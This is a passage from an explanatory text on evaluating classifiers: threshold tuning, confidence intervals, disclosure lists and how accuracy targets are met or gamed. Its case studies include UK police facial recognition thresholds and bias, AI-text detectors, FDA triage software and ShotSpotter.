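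The average loss is small, but one team's loss can be much larger. With 50 positives, the true sensitivity of the chosen threshold will usually be between 78% and 95%. A team that wants to be 95% sure of reaching 90% on new cases would have to lower the threshold until it catches 49 of its 50 tuning positives. With 500 positives, it would need to catch about 462, which adds far fewer false alarms.

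Searching for the best-looking threshold does more damage. In a small sample, the chosen threshold can fall between two neighbouring cases, with a particular positive just above it and a particular negative just below, but new patients won't have those exact scores. Leeflang and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, simulated studies that picked the threshold with the highest Youden index and reported its performance on the same patients. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 patients reported about 90% for each, and those with 200 patients about 86%.

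A threshold calculated from r avoids this search, since nobody chooses it by looking at the results. But the calibration still comes from data, so the team needs fresh cases to check it too.

### Freezing the threshold and measuring it elsewhere

Freezing the model and threshold means writing down the model version, the threshold and the rule used to choose it before anyone looks at the fresh cases. If sensitivity on those cases is 84% and the team lowers the threshold to get back to 90%, the cases have become tuning data, and the team needs another fresh set to measure performance at the new threshold.

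If the makers of the example classifier tune the threshold on half of their 10,000 cases and measure it on the other half, each half has only 250 positives. Cross-validation lets them use every case for both purposes. They divide the cases into ten parts, pick a threshold on nine, measure it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for measurement once. The average result estimates how well thresholds picked this way perform on new cases from the same source, but not on cases from other sources.

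The paediatric sepsis researchers tested their models on a later period, which is a harder test than a random split. They built the models on 1.6 million visits from January 2016 to February 2020 and tested them on 719,000 visits from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic had begun. Both sets of visits came from the same five health systems, so a hospital outside that group would still have to run its own check.

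In the evaluation of the two children's emergency departments, for example, the purchased model performed worse than its supplier had reported once the researchers accounted for the live threshold and the timing of alerts. The product may still have helped. After its introduction, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner, and the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. Because the evaluation compared two periods, other changes in care may also have contributed.

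An on-site check takes time when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.34%, a department needs nearly 15,000 visits to collect 50 children with sepsis. But staff can check the share of cases that the product flags in the first week, because this doesn't require diagnoses. Threshold B flags 8.25% of the example test set. If it flags 15% at a new site, either the cases or the scores are different, and the team should find out which before it turns on the alerts.

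### How many cases a measurement needs

The uncertainty of a sensitivity depends on the number of positives, however many negatives the test set also contains. If a product finds 450 of 500 positives, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.026,

so the result is 90% plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. For 45 of 50, the same formula gives plus or minus 8.3 points, but it is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. Wilson's method, a standard correction that most statistical software includes, gives a range of roughly 79% to 96%. Fifty positives are therefore too few to show that a product reaches even 80%.

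The usual margin-of-error formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A detector that flags none of 300 honest essays in a test could still have a false positive rate of 1%.

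The cases also have to be independent. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search for faces. At the strictest threshold, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Dividing 3 by 3,914 gives an upper limit of 0.08%. But the 3,914 photographs showed only 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably resemble that stranger in the next. Counting people instead of photographs gives an upper limit of 0.75%.

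The laboratory's figures for a lower threshold suggest that the truth is in between. At that threshold, the false match rate was 2.7%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. The photographs therefore seem to have carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

### Caps on false accusations

A cap on false positives suits software that detects machine-written text, because falsely accusing a student of cheating does serious harm. To set the threshold, a school needs essays that students certainly wrote themselves, such as work from before 2022. It runs them through the detector and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of the essays.

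Suppose the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays at this threshold, and a school receives 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written. The detector flags 40 of the 50, along with about 10 of the 950 human-written essays, so roughly one flag in five is false. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would flag 8 of them and still flag about 10 human-written ones, so more than half of the flags would be false.

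The cap limits the rate of false flags per essay, but the harm to a student depends on all the essays they submit. If false flags were random, a student who submitted 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one. In practice, false flags probably depend on how a student writes, so some students would face several accusations while most faced none.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call a limit of this kind a policy cap and compare detectors by how much machine-written text each catches while staying within it. Of the three commercial and one open-source detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

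Checking such a low cap takes many honest essays. If a detector flags 10 out of 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Showing that the true rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 essays with no false flags. New language models don't change the false positive rate, which depends only on what people write. They can change the detection rate, though, and when the detector's maker retrains it to keep up, the school has to measure both rates again.

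Under College of Policing guidance, British police using live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, should in most situations keep false alerts to 0.1% or less of the people who pass. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply about 3.3 million faces. A system that only just met the 0.1% cap would have raised about 3,300 false alerts on the same crowds, more than the number of correct ones. Most of the protection therefore came from setting a threshold much stricter than the cap required.

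### A police threshold that went up and came down again

Police also search for faces after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold as possible matches.

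The National Physical Laboratory tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. In the table, "right person returned" covers searches for people who were in the database. The other columns cover searches for people who were not in it, so any result was wrong.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned: everyone | White women | Black women |
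|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system returned more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

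The council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but describes a "once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office argues in its defence that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator checks every possible match, an investigating officer then reviews it, and police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

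Critics reply that nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members oversee the forces, called the bias "concerning". According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers have known about the bias since October 2024, the month the threshold came back down.

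The fall from 56% to 14% combines lost leads with avoided mistakes, so it doesn't show who was right. A rough calculation can separate the two if the higher threshold was 0.90 and the laboratory's rates held in real use. At those rates, a search for someone in the database would return the right person 91.9% of the time, and no search would return a wrong one. Results would then appear in 14% of searches if about 15% of searches were for people in the database. Of the original 56%, about 15 percentage points would have included the right person and 41 only wrong ones, so the higher threshold would have removed mostly mistakes.

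The assumptions favour the critics, however, because CCTV stills are usually worse than the volunteers' photographs. Correct matches therefore probably score lower in real use, and a high threshold would lose more of them. The laboratory warns that image quality may require a different threshold. Operators already accept or reject each possible match, so the police could have counted how many of the lost results operators had confirmed, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

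The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that searches at the operational setting return the right person over 99% of the time, if that person is in the database. Results on the laboratory's photographs suggest that this rate requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is considerable.

Whether the disparity is larger at a threshold of 0.80 or 0.70 depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points. At 0.80, the software returned wrong matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, but the rate for white women was 0.1% with a standard error just as large, so the exact ratio is unreliable. At 0.70, the ratio is only about five, but the gap is nearly six times as wide as at 0.80. The gap matters more for the people whose photographs are in the database,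 because it determines how many extra wrong matches there are.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the share of searches that returned the right person then differed by group, at 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. A threshold of 0.85 would have kept 97.4% of the correct matches overall and cut wrong matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a better compromise than 0.80 for almost any plausible r.

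The laboratory used balanced groups, unlike real searches. When it reweighted the results at the 0.70 threshold to match the mix of people police arrest, the chance that a search for someone outside the database would return a wrong face fell from 34% to 13%. Black women still accounted for 9% of the top wrong matches, though they made up only 1% of those arrests.

The government asked the police inspectorate to look into whether the bias had affected anyone. In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

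### Rechecking after an update

A new version of a model can change what a threshold does even if it ranks cases better. Suppose the example classifier's makers run B with a cutoff of 0.25, and an update lowers the score of every case in band 2 from 0.283 to 0.24. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the product now behaves like C and misses 300 positives instead of 150. The makers could detect this by running both versions on the same recent cases, because the number of flags would drop from 825 to 295.

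Never updating a model can mean keeping errors that a newer version has reduced. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier of the British police software reduced its false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a version it submitted in 2024.

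The Home Office has chosen replacement software from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports its results on the same photographs. The new software's scores run into the thousands, so the old thresholds cannot be reused. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software returned the right person every time and never a wrong one, for every group. At 2010, below that range, wrong matches were more common for people under 42, and at 7727, above it, the software missed Black people more often than white or Asian people.

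This is much better than the old software's result, but the laboratory found the range of thresholds using the same photographs that produced the perfect score. The photographs were also large and mostly sharp, and the test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, so a stranger's face had far fewer chances to score high. With 401 people, a perfect result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.75%.

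The Home Office planned to test the new software in operation in early 2026. Old cases would suit such a test if investigators later identified the person in the picture by other means. The police could fix a threshold of, say, 3500 in advance, run the original CCTV images against the full database, and count the correct and wrong matches for each group. They would also need pictures of people they know are not in the database to measure the false match rate.

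## Accuracy targets set by buyers, investors and regulators

After a company has frozen its threshold and tested it on fresh cases, it still has to show the result to investors, buyers and regulators, who often want to see a score of at least 80% or 90%. Such a target can affect which metric, threshold and test data the company reports, and sometimes how the product behaves.

### Startups that need to show a 9

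For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young American companies that used AI or predictive analytics. Seven of the 23 worked in healthcare and six in business analytics. The researchers asked how the companies chose data, models and evaluation criteria, and how they raised money. They then sorted transcript passages by theme and compared them.

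Many of the entrepreneurs took pride in testing their products rigorously, but found that investors and customers couldn't judge the tests or didn't care about them. Investors dismissed the science in two companies' pitches as "science projects" and "high school projects". Four entrepreneurs described outsiders with fixed ideas of what counts as good accuracy. One said the figure had to be 90% or above, even if that meant switching from top-3 to top-5 accuracy: "just people seeing a 9, they don't even think about what it's measuring".

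Top-k accuracy, used for products that choose among many categories, is the share of cases in which the right category is among the model's k best guesses. Suppose an app identifies plants in photographs, choosing from 100 species. The right species is its first guess 62% of the time, among its first three 84% of the time and among its first five 91% of the time. All three are valid accuracy figures, but only the top-5 figure would meet a 90% target.

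Raising k never lowers top-k accuracy, which is always 100% when k equals the number of categories. Random guessing gives an accuracy of k divided by the number of categories, so its top-5 accuracy is 5% with 100 species and 50% with ten. Top-5 accuracy is a sensible choice if a plant-identification app shows five pictures and lets the user pick. If the app labels the plant without asking, only top-1 accuracy describes what the user gets.

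Another entrepreneur trained a model on varied data so that it would work in more places. Competitors used more uniform data, which made their accuracy figures higher. The entrepreneur's company lost credibility in head-to-head comparisons, even though academics had independently validated its models.

A few companies looked for customers who would understand the evidence. One entrepreneur put many scientific references on the product's website, against marketers' advice. The entrepreneur said this attracted good early users but doubted it would make the product a blockbuster, so the approach may suit a company that needs a few demanding customers better than one that needs thousands.

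Winecoff and Watkins say that their sample is too small to represent AI startups in general, and that they could not explore any one theme in depth. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts. They interviewed no investors or customers, so the evidence that investors want a 9 comes from people who had pitched to them. The interviews are good evidence that this pressure exists and of how some companies respond, but they can't show how common the pressure is.

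### What one classifier can truthfully claim

Top-k accuracy isn't useful for a product with only two outcomes, but its makers can switch to another metric. The example classifier scores 90% or higher on several metrics.

| Claim | Threshold | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "96% accurate" | C | It misses 300 of the 500 positives, and flagging nobody is 95% accurate |
| "99% specific" | C | It finds only 40% of the positives |
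| "90% sensitive" | A | 1,900 of its 2,350 flags are false alarms |
| "99% of the cases it clears are negative" | A | 95% of all cases are negative anyway |
| "AUC of 0.90" | none | The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't tell a buyer how many flags to expect |

All five claims are true, and a salesperson could put them on one page. Even B, which has a precision of 42% and an F1 of 0.53, has a specificity of 95% and an accuracy of 94%.

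If a buyer asks for sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, the example classifier can reach at most about 84% on both, by flagging all cases in the top two bands and a random 71% of those in band 3.

### Too many AUCs just above 0.8

Researchers often describe an AUC with a word as well as a number, but the scales they use differ. On one published scale, 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 is "excellent" and anything higher is "outstanding". On a second, 0.8 to 0.9 is "good" and 0.6 to 0.7 is "poor", while on a third, 0.6 to 0.7 is "acceptable". The first Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, which is "poor" on the second scale and "acceptable" on the third. The boundaries have no clear origin or scientific basis, and are probably at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 because people like round numbers.

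Even arbitrary labels can influence researchers who want a better one for their model. To look for this influence, a team downloaded all of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, in July 2022. A program searched more than 19 million abstracts and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of them. About 30% of these values were the ends of confidence intervals rather than the AUCs themselves.

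The team sorted the AUCs into bins 0.01 wide and counted the values in each. Nobody knows what the counts would be if researchers reported every result, but they should rise and fall smoothly, because there is no reason for model quality to jump at exactly 0.80. The team fitted a spline with four degrees of freedom to the counts, a smooth curve that bends too gently to follow a sudden jump. It then subtracted the curve from the actual counts.

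Far more AUC values than expected fell just above 0.7, and fewer than expected fell between there and 0.8. The count jumped again just above 0.8 and just above 0.9. The differences added up to thousands of results. Fewer values than expected also fell between 0.54 and 0.55, perhaps because an AUC that low looks like guessing. The pattern remained when the team used only the highest AUC in each abstract, and when it used only the results sections.

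The extraction program made some mistakes, such as picking up the 0.8 in a sentence explaining that 0.8 is a good AUC. Such mistakes would add extra values at the boundary and partly fill the gap below the jump, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

Journals could produce the same pattern by rejecting papers with unimpressive AUCs, so the team repeated the analysis for *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty. The jump just above 0.8 was there too, which suggests that authors' behaviour explains part of it. The check isn't conclusive, because authors may never submit a disappointing model to any journal. The counts also can't show which papers are affected, since many models with a reported AUC of 0.81 really are that good.

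### Picking the best of ten tries

A team can reach a target without making anything up, by trying several versions of a model and reporting the best one. Suppose every version has a true AUC of 0.78, and the test set is small enough to give a standard error of 0.02. About 4,000 cases with 200 positives would do that. A result above 0.80 is then one standard error above the truth, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries is above 0.80 is

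1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 82%.

If a team tests several versions of a model that each have a true accuracy of 0.78, four tries give it a 50% chance that at least one will meet the target by luck. The best of ten versions scores 0.81 on average, but the chosen version will average 0.78 again on fresh cases.

Ten versions tested on the same cases aren't independent, because a lucky set of cases helps all of them. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one is above 0.80 falls to about 37%, still more than twice the chance with a single try. A larger test set also lowers the chance. With the example classifier's 10,000 cases and 500 positives, the standard error would be about 0.012, and ten independent tries would have a 42% chance of producing a result above 0.80.

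Researchers may not think of this as cheating. Trying different inputs, settings or ways of handling missing data is normal work, and it feels natural to stop when the result looks good. The problem is that they measure each try on the same cases that supply the final figure. In Roth's experiments, described earlier, picking the best of several models on the test data raised the AUC by an average of 0.040. That is twice the increase needed to take a model with a true AUC of 0.78 to 0.80.

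### Minimum figures for medical triage software

Regulators also use round numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. One category of these devices is triage software for medical images. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care*, a review of such products for stroke, describes them as helping doctors prioritize urgent cases. The software moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list so that those patients get attention sooner.

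Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA filings, lists the goals and results for a version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage software. The FDA reviewed this version as K250248 and found it substantially equivalent to an existing device. Innolitics also covers two other versions, K243548 and K253265. The latter looks for free gas in the abdomen. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

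| Filing | Goals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K250248 | at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 91.7% (87.5–94.9) | 91.4% (87.3–94.6) |
| K243548 | above 80% for each, and AUC above 0.95 | 95.2% (89.1–98.4) | 95.1% (91.2–97.6) |
| K253265 | above 80% for each | 94.2% (89.6–97.2) | 94.6% (90.7–97.2) |

Each filing has goals for both sensitivity and specificity, so a product can't pass by flagging everything or nothing. But K250248 had no goal for precision, which was 22.2%. Given the product's sensitivity and specificity, that precision implies a prevalence of about 2.6%. At that prevalence, a product that only just met both goals would have a precision of about 10%, or about nine false alarms for every true one.

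Ten per cent may be acceptable for software that only reorders a list, since a false alarm costs other patients a short wait.

A target is stricter if it applies to the lower confidence limit rather than to the measured value. A product with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% has about an even chance of measuring above 80% in a test, but only about a 2.5% chance of having a lower confidence limit above 80%. With 100 positives, a product would have to find at least 88 to meet the stricter target. All three products in the table would meet it.

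IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorized, looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports that its goals were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, and that it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its lower limit is below the 85% goal.

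*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* is another example of a target spreading from one product to another. It tests software that looks for hazards in messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its benchmark of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity is based on the trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease. But a missed emergency in a message can do harm within hours, while diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly. The harm from a missed case relative to a false alarm is probably quite different, and so is the prevalence.

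If companies adjusted their tests to meet the FDA's goals, results might bunch just above 80%, as the AUCs in PubMed do above 0.8. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* includes results for nine triage products that the FDA cleared between March 2019 and March 2021. Their lowest sensitivity is 86.9% and their lowest specificity is 84.7%, so they show no sign of bunching at 80%. However, nine products are too few to be conclusive, their goals may have differed, and the list leaves out any product that failed. Nobody seems to have done an analysis like the PubMed one on the FDA's full set of summaries.

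Two of the entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed disagreed about how hard the FDA's standards are to meet. One thought the required amount of data was "relatively low", although expensive to produce. The other had wanted to sell software that declares a medical test normal, and said it would have to do "better than humanly possible". Both could be right, because a missed finding does far more harm when software clears patients without a doctor's review than when it reorders a list. The first entrepreneur added that customers respond better to FDA approval than to statistics. If so, a company has little commercial reason to report how far it exceeds the minimum.

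### ShotSpotter's guarantee

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire in more than 170 towns and cities. When at least three sensors pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from and filters out sounds that are probably not shots. An employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually in under a minute, whether to alert the police. SoundThinking, the company that runs it, was called ShotSpotter until 2023.

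In 2017 ShotSpotter guaranteed 80% accuracy for its gunshot sensors. Paul Greene, one of its forensic analysts, testified at an attempted murder trial that the guarantee came from "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", and added, "We have to tell them something" (San Francisco Examiner, *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy*, 2017). The sensors in the neighbourhood concerned had not been retested since installation. Ralph Clark, the chief executive, told the Examiner that 80% was "basically our subscription warranty" and that customers usually experienced far better accuracy.

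ShotSpotter's accuracy claims have since gone up. ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* notes that the company has claimed anything from 80% to 97%. In a statement rejecting an article by VICE, ShotSpotter (2021) denied that its accuracy figures came from its marketing department. It said that the system was 97% accurate in 2019 and 2020, according to police reports, and that its contracts promised 90%. The statement doesn't contradict Greene's testimony, because the 97% is a measurement rather than a guarantee. The company also sued VICE for defamation, but the Delaware Superior Court dismissed the case in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) without ruling on the system's accuracy.

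The 97% figure depends on what police departments tell the company. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) point out that an alert counts as an error only if police report it as wrong. In 2020 and the first half of 2021, Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts, or 91%. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company has largely skipped the validation tests and error-rate analysis expected of forensic methods. SoundThinking's product page still advertises "97% Accuracy".

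### New York's 90% target

New York's police department (NYPD) has used ShotSpotter since 2015, and its contract has included a 90% target since 2022. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the contract says that the system will detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it to within 25 metres. That describes sensitivity. But the formula for checking the target is

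alerts / (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors didn't detect, and false negatives are shootings that the software or the reviewer dismissed as other noise. Both are misses, so FN here counts both. The alerts include false alarms as well as real gunfire, so the formula is (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN), whereas sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN). Each false alarm adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises the result.

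| | A | B | C | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| New York's formula | 98% | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 19% | 42% | 68% | 5% |

If the makers of the example classifier had signed this contract, B would fail. They could make it pass by sending the customer 525 more false alarms, which would raise the result to exactly 90% without finding any more positives.

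The count of misses is also too low, because the company learns of a miss only if the police find out about the shooting some other way. In January 2022 there were 102 alerts in Manhattan and 20 known misses, which gives a result of 84%. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings in the city go unreported. If the police learned of only a quarter of the shootings that the sensors missed, there were 80 misses, and the result would be 56%. This is rough, since people may be more likely to report a shooting when somebody is hurt. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026) similarly notes that there is no estimate of the true number of gunshots in the areas of Detroit that ShotSpotter covers.

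The target did have some effect. Manhattan's results were below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company said it had moved and replaced sensors there, and in the first half of 2023 every borough was above 90%. Better sensors would produce that improvement, but so would reviewers who let more doubtful sounds through, and the formula doesn't separate the two causes.

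The penalties were small. If SoundThinking misses the target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it gives up two weeks of that borough's fees. The company says it paid $90,756 between 2022, when the penalties were introduced, and June 2024. That is about half a per cent of its fees for the period, at the annual rates it lists.

### Alerts that nobody could confirm

The Comptroller's auditors found that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings. Police found that 47 (5%) were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings.

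SoundThinking replied that a shooting often leaves no evidence. Revolvers don't eject shell casings, people who fire from a car may leave the casings inside it, victims run away and witnesses refuse to talk. The NYPD made similar objections. The company also linked to five recordings of what it says is obvious gunfire, from alerts the police had not confirmed.

The reply is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily a false one. Precision in June 2023 was 13% if none of the 771 unsettled alerts was gunfire and 95% if all of them were. The Comptroller's office later overlooked this. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, the comptroller, said the system sends officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, which treats every unsettled alert as a false alarm. (The office sent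 the renewal back for procedural reasons, not because of the audit.)

But the company chose the five recordings, so they don't show that most of the 771 were gunfire. A better test would take a random sample of the unsettled alerts, mix in recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks, and have listeners with no stake in the result classify them all. If gunfire is as easy to recognize as the company says, this test would cost little to run.

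San Jose, California, has shown that a city can narrow the range of possible precision by counting false alarms as well as confirmed gunfire. Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* reports the results of the city's test of a rival system from Flock Safety. In the first four months, the city confirmed 50% of the alerts as gunfire and found 34% to be false, so precision was between 50% and 66%. After Flock recalibrated its sensors, the city confirmed 81% and found 7% to be false, so precision was between 81% and 93%.

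Low precision wouldn't by itself make ShotSpotter a bad purchase. New York officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on the 818 alerts that they didn't confirm, or three and a half hours for each confirmed shooting. A police chief might accept that, but people had also called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Counting only the other 33, officers spent about 13 hours for each one. Officers also reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, and the NYPD says the real gain is larger because callers hesitate before they dial.

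A cost ratio based only on officers' hours would leave out the harm to people who live in the covered areas. Critics of the system worry that false alarms lead to over-policing of minority neighbourhoods, because officers arrive expecting a crime where there was none. The bank's $75 figure for a blocked payment similarly left out the customer's embarrassment.

### When a fixed target is worth having

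Buyers can understand a fixed target such as "at least 80%" without a statistician, and regulators can apply the same target to every company. The parties can also agree on it before anyone sees the results. New York could check its target every month from a few counts, which was much easier than arguing each time about the harm of a missed shooting, and it collected money when the company fell short.

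A fixed target should at least keep out useless products, but some targets don't even do that when 5% of cases are positive.

| Target | Flag nobody | Flag everybody | Example classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 90% | passes | fails | B and C pass |
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | fails | passes | A passes |
| New York's formula, at least 90% | fails | passes | A passes |
| AUC of at least 0.90 | fails | fails | passes at any threshold |
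| Sensitivity and specificity both at least 80% | fails | fails | A passes |

The last two targets exclude both useless products. But the AUC target doesn't limit the threshold, so a company could meet it and then ship C to a hospital that needs A. The pair of 80% targets limits the threshold but can select the wrong one. At r = 5, it would accept A, which costs 2,150, and reject B, which costs 1,225. A buyer can avoid this by requiring the model to reach 80% on both measures at at least one threshold, then choosing the operating threshold with the lowest cost.

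A buyer who knows r can also limit the total cost of errors in the contract. With r = 5, for example, the limit could be 60% of the cost of having no product. On the example test set, having no product costs 2,500, so the limit is 1,500. B passes, while A and C, at 1,595, fail. Adding 525 false alarms to B would no longer help, because its cost would rise to 1,750. The number of false alarms is the only count this target requires beyond those in New York's formula.

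For gunfire detection, the buyer and seller would have to agree in advance on how to classify alerts that the police can't confirm or rule out, for example by having independent listeners review a random sample. The buyer should also test on cases the seller has never seen and allow only one attempt. Otherwise, a seller with ten versions of a model that falls slightly short of the target has a good chance of passing with one of them.

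## Reporting a performance figure and checking one

A contract that limits the cost of errors, like a figure in a brochure, is useful only if the buyer and seller count the same cases in the same way. Most of the misleading figures in the earlier sections were calculated correctly but left out one fact, such as the threshold or the share of positives in the test set. A seller can list those facts on a single page, and a buyer can use the same page as a list of questions.

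### A disclosure list

The table fills in the list for the example classifier at threshold B, with r = 5. The exclusions are the ones assumed earlier, and the labelling method and age groups are also invented.

| Item | Entry for the example classifier | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | version 1 of the model, flags scores of 0.167 or higher | check that the live product has the same setting |
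| Outcome counts | TP 350, FP 475, FN 150, TN 9,025 | calculate any metric |
| Prevalence | 500 of 10,000 (5%), with no enrichment | recalculate precision for another population |
| Population and exclusions | 10,400 consecutive cases, less 250 unreadable images and 150 with no diagnosis | compare them with its own cases |
| Unit and label | one score per case; two specialists who haven't seen the score decide who is positive | tell patients from alerts, and judge the label |
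| How the seller chose the threshold | lowest cost at r = 5, fixed before the test | rule out tuning on the test cases |
| Intervals (95%) | sensitivity 66–74%, specificity 94.6–95.4%, precision 39–46% | plan for the worse end |
| Subgroups | sensitivity 74% at age 40 and over (296 of 400), 54% under 40 (54 of 100) | find out whom the product fails |
| Calibration | scores of 0.678, 0.283, 0.066 and 0.007, equal to the share of positives in each band | set its own threshold |
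| Net benefit over a range | 0.019 at r = 3, rising to 0.032 at r = 14; flagging everybody is below zero throughout | see whether the product is worth using at its own r |

The subgroup row affects the assessment most. The product's overall sensitivity is 70%, but it misses nearly half of the positives aged under 40, and a gap of 20 points is too large to attribute to chance with these counts. Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If a group had ten positives and the product found seven, the true sensitivity could be between about 40% and 89%. A seller should therefore give counts for each group, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a good result.

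If a seller will publish only one thing, it should be the number of positives and negatives in each score band. The example classifier's four-row table of these counts is enough to calculate its AUC, Brier score and calibration, and its net benefit at any threshold.

### What the reporting standards add

Van Calster and colleagues consider four items essential for medical models that estimate probabilities: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores with positives and negatives shown separately. They accept sensitivity with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative), only as a supplement. They also ask for confidence intervals on everything except the measures of usefulness, where statisticians still disagree about using such intervals.

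These priorities suit a model whose users will each choose their own threshold. A buyer whose product comes with the threshold already set needs the four counts first, to estimate how many people will get a wrong result next month.

The plot of scores deserves to be better known. For the example classifier, it would show 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the positives in the four score bands, from highest to lowest, and 1%, 4%, 15% and 80% of the negatives. Adding the percentages from the highest band down gives the sensitivity and false positive rate at each threshold. An ROC curve contains the same points but usually doesn't show which threshold produced each one.

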